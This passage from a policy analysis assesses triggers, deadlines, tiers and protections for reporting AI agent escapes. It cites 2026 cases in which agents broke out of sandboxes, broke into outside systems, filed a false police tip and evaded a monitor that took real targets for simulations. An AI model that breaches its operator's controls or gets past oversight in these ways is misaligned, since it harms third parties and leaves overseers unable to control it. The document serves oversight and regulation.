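| Third-party access | 4 | 1 | 50–63% |
| Control breach | 6 | 2 | 75–100% |

The harm-based trigger is worded generously here. The American state laws clearly cover none of the eight cases and at best cover one, Hugging Face, so their recall is between 0% and 13%. With a clause on uninstructed submissions to public authorities, the third-party-access trigger would also catch the visa and police cases, raising its recall to 75–88%.

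The control-breach trigger's high score is partly circular. By definition, an agent escapes when it goes outside its operator's limits, so a trigger based on those limits was likely to catch most escapes. The score is a poor guide to how many of the events the trigger catches are worth a regulator's time.

Recall also depends on what counts as one case. If each of Claude's four break-ins and Gemini's three counted as a separate case, there would be 13 cases, and the third-party-access trigger would clearly catch nine of them. Its lower recall figure would rise from 50% to 69%, even though the law would be the same.

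### The cases nobody disclosed

These eight cases are known only because someone disclosed them, so they are a biased sample. Break-ins at the operator's own company are less likely to come to light, because there is usually no outside victim to reveal them. The sample therefore probably makes the third-party-access trigger look better than it is. If there were four more escapes like the one on OpenAI's own computers, that trigger's lower figure would fall to 4 out of 12, or 33%, while the control-breach trigger's would rise to 83%.

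Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent tests, which found that models had used various faults in their sandboxes' set-up without compromising any outside system. Some of these incidents may have been control breaches, but none would have met a third-party-access trigger.

The sample also leaves out most minor events. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. A third-party-access trigger would probably cover both kinds of case, although Anthropic judged that they had minimal impact. Adding them to the table would improve that trigger's recall, but a regulator might not want the extra reports.

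### A stress test on ten other incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise on when an AI incident needs an international response. It used the rules as they stood in April 2026, before the summer's escapes. Its framework sorts incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert, and those that need neither.

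It applies eight criteria in order. Assessors first check whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the subject is excluded, as military uses are under some laws. Under the third criterion, an incident goes straight to the top group if it involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control, even if no one has been harmed. Assessors then check whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones and how severe the combined harm is. The last three criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible harm in other countries, and near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

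The researchers walked ten incidents through these steps, asking what evidence was available at each point, then changed some facts to see when the result would change. Five incidents needed coordination, two merited an alert and three needed neither. From this exercise and from the text of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, they identified four patterns that cause rules to miss incidents:

1. The rule waits for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next.
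2. The rule assesses each incident alone. Grok, a chatbot with an image generator, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each might rate as moderate harm, but together they were severe.
3. The threshold is hard to test. A developer can't easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed EU duties that protect fundamental rights.
4. The rule looks for separate events when the harm is continuous, such as psychological harm from long use of chatbots.

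The first pattern explains the missed cases in the harm column, and the third explains some of the doubtful ones, because "significant" is no easier to test than an infringement of rights. The second matters for the visa applications, which look more serious as a batch of 20 than one at a time. The fourth applies less to escapes, which usually have a beginning and an end. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, omits it from a shorter list of patterns.

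Of the ten incidents, the closest to an escape involved a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. It merited only an alert, although an agent that attacks a stranger seems close to the loss of control that should trigger immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model, so it was hard to say whose control it had escaped.

The study supports the table's result for harm-based triggers, but it is weaker evidence than the term "stress test" suggests. Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework and had no independent list of incidents that should escalate, so they could not calculate what share of those incidents their framework would catch. They also acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, and the same is true of the table above.

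### A formula for the number of reports

The number of reports a trigger brings in each year can be estimated as follows:

**reports = agent runs × rate of qualifying events × share detected ÷ events per report**

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. The rate is the share of runs that contain an event the trigger covers.

UK AISI measured a control-breach rate of 8.2% in its test, where agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. This rate would be far too high for most agents, because the runs were unusual hacking tests with open internet access, no filters against misuse and sometimes a faulty prompt. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

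Even within that test, the rate varied widely by model, from 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) to 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35) and zero for the other five models (44 runs). Rates can also change quickly. When Anthropic recreated a faulty hacking challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

In Anthropic's July search, Claude broke into real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or 0.004%, about 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate. The rates differ partly because Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI counted any action against real people or organisations. Most of Anthropic's runs may also have had no working route to the internet.

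A third, much rougher figure falls between these two. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of the model's responses. The rate per run could be higher because a run contains many responses. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the roughly 40,000 old transcripts that AISI rechecked after its incident held close to four million messages, or about 100 each. If a typical run had 100 responses, up to 1% of runs would include such an attempt.

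In the next table, the high value is AISI's measured rate. The low value is Anthropic's rate for break-ins, which is probably too low for control breaches in similar tests. Every other number is an assumption. The last column shows how the total changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Fewest reports | Middle | Most reports | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
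| Agent runs a year, all developers covered | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 5 to 500 |
| Runs with a control breach | 0.004% | 0.1% | 8.2% | 2 to 4,100 |
| Share detected | 20% | 50% | 90% | 20 to 90 |
| Events per report | 100 | 10 | 1 | 5 to 500 |

With every input at its middle value, a million runs contain 1,000 control breaches, of which operators detect 500 and send 50 reports. The breach rate has the largest effect on the number of reports. Moving it from low to high multiplies that number by about 2,000, while the number of runs and the grouping of events each change it by a factor of 100. With all inputs at their extremes, the total could be as low as one report in 125 years or as high as 738,000 a year, so the middle figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

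The number of runs may also be too low. Anthropic's July search covered only some of one company's hacking tests, and its later search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A law that also applied to customers' agents would involve far more runs, though the rate of serious breaches would presumably be much lower.

The share of incidents detected affects the total number of reports least, but it also limits recall. Anthropic's first search found six of the seven runs now known to have involved break-ins. When it tested newer monitors on its three main incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Operators without such tools or good records would probably detect a much smaller share.

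The middle case can be extended to the other triggers with a few more assumptions.

| Trigger | Further assumption | Events | Detected | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control breach | None | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Third-party access | One breach in ten enters a third party's system | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Harm | Half of those cause a loss | 50 | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| Capability | Developers test 20 new models a year, and all can hack unaided | – | – | 20 |

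Anthropic's July rate would give about 43 break-ins per million runs, so the assumed 100 is at least the right order of magnitude for hacking tests. The formula doesn't apply to capability reports, because they depend on the number of models rather than runs. A list of four abilities, as in California's abandoned clause, could bring up to 80 reports.

### Grouping repeated events

In the middle case, grouping events with the same cause reduces 500 reports to 50, though the actual reduction could be larger or smaller. One report could have covered AISI's whole test. Claude's seven break-in runs would have led to four reports if each incident were reported separately.

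A rule that grouped events by technical cause might even have put all four break-ins into a single report, because they all came from misconfigured tests built by the same outside company. That report would be enough for a regulator if it listed every victim and the number of runs, but each victim would still need its own notice.

Operators could abuse a loose rule by naming a cause so broad that it would cover nearly every escape, such as "the model ignored its limits". Gomez and colleagues divide causes into technical faults, model capabilities and circumstances, and set a different time window for each, so that an operator can't add new events to an old report indefinitely.

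Grouping can also increase the number of reports. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, requires them to combine related incidents with the same root cause when they assess severity. Several incidents that are each too small to report may cross the threshold together. An AI law could require one report for each cause and base the severity assessment on all the events behind it. Claude's 19 visa applications in August would produce one report, and the regulator would judge them as a batch.

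### Would a regulator have enough staff?

Suppose a regulator has ten analysts who each spend 1,500 hours a year on incident reports, for a total of 15,000 hours. Suppose also that reading a report and calling the operator takes eight hours, and that one report in ten leads to a 200-hour investigation. Each report would then take 28 hours on average.

| Scenario for the control-breach trigger | Reports a year | Staff hours | Share of capacity |
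|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 50 | 1,400 | 9% |
| Middle case, no grouping | 500 | 14,000 | 93% |
| AISI's rate, with grouping | 4,100 | 114,800 | 765% |

Grouping turns a task that would take up nearly the whole office into a small one. The analysts could handle about 535 reports a year. With the other inputs at their middle values, they would reach that limit when roughly 1.1% of runs contained a breach. That is close to the rough ceiling of 1% derived from Anthropic's monitoring but far below the rate in AISI's test.

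The third-party-access trigger would leave the office with much more spare capacity. Its five reports would take only about 1,040 hours even if every one led to a full investigation. At AISI's rate, the trigger would bring in 410 reports if one breach in ten still reached a third party's system, and the office could handle those at the usual 28 hours each.

### Combining the triggers

A combined trigger would require a report when an agent breaches its operator's controls and reaches a third party, or when the breach is severe. A breach would count as severe if the agent gained administrator rights outside its sandbox, interfered with its monitoring or could not be stopped promptly. An operator that can't rule these out would also have to report.

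How well this works depends on what "reaches" means. If it means the same as in the third-party-access trigger, the only result that changes is for the break-in at OpenAI's own computers, which becomes reportable because it was severe, and recall is 63–75%. If "reaches" also includes sending a third party something false or malicious, the AISI test and the visa applications count too. Only the police tip stays doubtful, because Claude's instructions arguably allowed it to submit the form. Recall rises to 88–100%.

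| Version | Share of control breaches covered (assumption) | Reports in the middle case | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All significant control breaches | 100% | 50 | 75–100% |
| Combined, entry to a third party's system only | 15% | 7 or 8 | 63–75% |
| Combined, including false or malicious submissions | 25% | 12 or 13 | 88–100% |

The broader version appears to catch at least as many cases as the control-breach trigger while producing a quarter as many reports. The lower end of its range is higher because it replaces the word "significant" with facts that an operator can usually check. But the comparison favours the combined trigger, because its wording was chosen with the eight cases in mind. A fairer test would use cases that did not influence the wording. The trigger would cover the October attack on Epoch AI's website, because the agents impersonated the organisation's staff, and it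 would also cover the takeover of the German wiki, but two cases are too few for a proper test.

The saving also depends on most breaches staying inside the operator's systems. In AISI's test, all ten runs with unsanctioned actions targeted real people or organisations, so the broader version might have covered all ten. If agents with open internet access usually behave like that, the combined trigger would bring almost as many reports as the control-breach trigger.

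It would also miss some early warnings. OpenAI would have had to report its agents' takeover of the package server, discovered on 5 July, because they had gained administrator-level control. The suspicious scanning in June would have counted only if OpenAI could not rule out something worse. The agents' access to the internet in May would have counted only if the law treated any exit from a supposedly sealed sandbox as severe. If such exits made up another 30% of control breaches, including them would raise the number of reports in the middle case from 12 or 13 to about 28. Those 28 reports would take the ten analysts about 770 hours, or 5% of their time.

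## What deadlines, tiers and protections would keep the reports useful?

A law can cover many events without requiring a separate report on each. Under the GDPR, organisations must record every breach, including those too minor to report, so that the regulator can check their decisions later. A law on escapes could use three tiers, with "severe" meaning the same as in the combined trigger.

| Tier | Events | Who hears, and when |
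|---|---|---|
| Log | Every control breach and near miss that the operator detects | Nobody outside, unless an auditor asks |
| Summary | Breaches that were not severe and reached no third party, plus near misses | The regulator, at regular intervals |
| Prompt report | Breaches that were severe or reached a third party, or where the operator can't rule this out | The regulator within days, and the third party sooner |

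In the middle case estimated earlier, operators detect 500 control breaches a year. About 125 would belong in the top tier and, once grouped by cause, would produce 12 or 13 prompt reports. The other 375 would go into summaries. If five developers each sent one summary a month, the office would receive 60 a year. At ten hours each, the summaries would take up 4% of a ten-analyst office's time. If breaches became ten times as common, the office would receive about 125 prompt reports and still 60 summaries, though the summaries would be longer.

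California could add escapes to the quarterly risk summaries that large developers already send it, but a quarter is too long to wait for a warning. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 26 May. If summaries were due two weeks after each period ended, a quarterly summary would have arrived on 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and a monthly one on 14 June, nearly four weeks before the attack began.

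Operators would be tempted to put embarrassing events in the summary instead of reporting them promptly. Listing the facts that make a breach severe would limit this. The law could also require a prompt report whenever an agent escapes a second time through the same weakness, since the first repair has evidently failed.

### When should the clock start?

If a deadline runs from the event itself rather than its detection, operators can be punished for not reporting something they haven't noticed. But they can gain time by deciding slowly if the deadline starts only when they find that the event qualifies. DORA, the EU law for financial firms, limits that delay by requiring a firm to report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

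Escapes add another possible starting point for deadlines, because an operator may know about an attack before it knows its own agent was responsible. The deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. In the Hugging Face attack, that was 20 July, so the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July.

In the table, the deadlines for the three state laws come from Fischer and Presta, and the others from the laws and the Code themselves.

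| Rule | Deadlines |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm; then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
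| GDPR | 72 hours from awareness (96 under the proposed reform) |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS 2) | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | 72 hours after a company reasonably believes that a covered incident has happened; 24 hours after a ransom payment |

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies don't have to comply until a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved the target to May 2026.

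Events at OpenAI in early July show how much the length of a deadline can matter. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of its package server. A 72-hour deadline from detection would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. That might not have given a regulator enough time to prevent the attack, but California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

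The link between time limits and lower identity theft is too weak to justify setting the deadline at any particular number of hours. Short deadlines can also lead to premature reports, as they did among listed companies.

Staged reports reduce this problem. The first report could be a few lines on what the operator detected, which systems the agent reached, whether staff had stopped it and whom they had told. The operator could withdraw the report if the event turned out not to qualify. An analysis of the cause may take longer than the month NIS 2 allows. Anthropic was still correcting its account of its first three break-ins more than a month after finding them. The Code's four-weekly updates suit such cases better than a single final report.

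### A timetable for the Philadelphia tip

One possible rule would give an operator 24 hours from detection to tell the affected party, 72 hours to tell the regulator and a further month to file a final report. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected Claude's false tip in late September, and the table uses 28 September as the assumed detection date.

| Date | Step | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
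| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September (assumed) | Anthropic detects it | 72 |
| 29 September | Notice to the police due | 73 |
| 1 October | First report to the regulator due | 75 |
| 7 October | Anthropic actually told the police | 81 |
| 1 November | Final report due | 106 |

The police would have heard only eight days sooner under the rule. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic had noticed anything, and a deadline that runs from detection can't shorten that part. The law could shorten it with a separate duty to look for incidents, such as requiring operators to scan the transcripts of any test with live internet access within a week of the test. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, so a large developer can manage scans on this scale.

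The tip might well belong in the summary tier, since Claude used a public form and the website marked the message as spam. The September summary would then have reached the regulator soon enough, in mid-October, but that would have been too late for detectives if they had been following a false lead. The deadline for telling an affected party should therefore not depend on the event's tier.

### Protecting candour without protecting negligence

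Because a candid report can help someone sue the operator, a law could offer three levels of protection. Confidentiality keeps the report from the public. California provides this by exempting incident reports from its public records law. An evidence rule would go further and stop courts and regulators from using the report against the operator, though the same facts could still be proved from logs or witnesses. Full immunity would block the claim itself.

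*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommends safe harbours from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. GovAI's suggestion to pilot safe harbours first seems wise, since nobody has measured their effect on AI developers.

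Protection matters most for grave events, because operators have the most to lose by reporting them, but full immunity would remove a reason to prevent escapes. For example, an operator that could buy a better sandbox for €200,000 a year, and otherwise expected to pay its agents' victims €500,000 a year in damages, would buy the sandbox. If reporting each escape cancelled the damages, the operator would save money by keeping the worse sandbox and reporting the escapes, and the victims would bear the loss.

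An evidence rule avoids most of this because victims keep their claims. The rule would matter more if Congress passed the Hawley–Murphy bill, because an honest report of one escape could then help make the company liable for the next one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it to NASA's confidential reporting scheme within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts, and the agency still records the violation. An AI regulator could similarly waive its fines for an operator that reports on time, preserves its logs and repairs the fault, but not for one that hides an event or lets the same fault recur.

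A memo dated 7 December gives US federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. The memo covers voluntary reports, including those about incidents that no law requires companies to disclose. If Congress required companies to report escapes, it would probably have to write separate protections for those reports.

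The memo's legal basis is also uncertain. Companies that share threat data have relied on liability protection in a 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported in November that the law was due to expire in December, whereas Stan writes that Congress let the protections lapse in January.

### Logs, audits and investigations

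Tiers work only if someone can check the incidents placed in the lowest one. Under the federal guidance on control incidents, logs should be hard to tamper with, and the 2026 cases suggest how long operators should keep them. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later, so a company that deleted transcripts after 90 days would never have found it. Keeping logs for a year would have been enough for every case in this sample, but the sample contains only escapes that someone found in time. The Code of Practice requires developers to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this does not help with an incident nobody has recognised yet.

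Storing everything for years also creates a privacy risk, because transcripts from customers' agents may contain private emails or medical details that thieves could steal. Operators could keep test transcripts in full but retain only a list of actions from customers' agents, such as the sites visited, credentials used and files changed.

An auditor who only read transcripts at random would usually miss rare break-ins. At the rate found in Anthropic's July search, a random sample of 1,000 runs has only a 4% chance of including a break-in, and the auditor would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. The auditor would do better to run an independent monitor over all the logs, then read the runs it flags and a smaller random sample of those it doesn't. Auditors should start with developers that report nothing, since the lack of reports may mean either that the sandbox is excellent or that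 the monitor is poor.

The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These pledges are voluntary, the companies choose their own auditors, and the audits have no completion deadline. A law could require these auditors to compare each company's log with its reports and tell the regulator about any omissions.

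The most serious events need an investigator the operator does not control, unlike the outside researchers whose terms OpenAI set. GovAI wants such investigations to be compulsory, but EU rules do not require them. If one in ten prompt reports led to an investigation, there would be about one investigation a year in the middle case, so cost is a poor reason to leave them voluntary.

### Who should receive the reports?

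The identity theft studies give some reason to prefer an expert recipient over a public notice. Each of the three obvious candidates for that role lacks something.

State offices have a clear legal mandate. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Singer and colleagues list how to triage them among the choices California still faces in implementing the law, and say the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A state also has little power to warn a victim in Australia or compel a developer's foreign customers to act.

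The EU AI Office can demand documents and impose large fines, which makes it a strong enforcer but may also make developers less candid with it.

The federal government has the most technical expertise, through NIST and the security agencies, but the weakest legal basis. The task force designing its reporting process has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The Commerce Department's centre for AI safety is supposed to be an independent division, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*), so a developer might reasonably worry about where its report would end up.

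Companies can also warn one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. The agreement could help members learn quickly from one company's faulty sandbox, but it could not replace a regulator because members have no power to check one another's logs.

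Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems run by regulators from those run by non-regulatory agencies. A law on escapes could use both. Prompt reports would go to a regulator with enforcement powers, while summaries and near misses would go to a technical body that can't impose fines, as in NASA's scheme. Operators should file once, on one form, and the recipient should pass the report on. SB 53 is compatible with this, since it lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict. The law should also name a contact in each agency that might be a victim, so that warnings don't go to a general inbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

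### Where the federal process and the bills stand

The White House task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the 120 days run from that date, they end on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force assigned the reporting process to Emil Michael, the senior defence official. Reuters reported that on 12 November he described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. The task force has not published a reporting trigger, deadline or form.

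Its tone has changed more than its rules. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael has also threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate. The December memo instead offers lighter liability. Threats and protection can work together, but only if developers know in advance whether a report will lead to punishment or protection.

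Congress has passed no law that defines an AI incident or requires anyone to report one. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that the final federal framework for AI companies also left out a process for public incident reporting. The bills that followed the summer's escapes focus on other remedies. The Hawley–Murphy bill deals with liability. The Stop Rogue AI Act would set standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down agents, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill from Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The department could hardly use that power in time unless someone told it about the emergency.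 Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.
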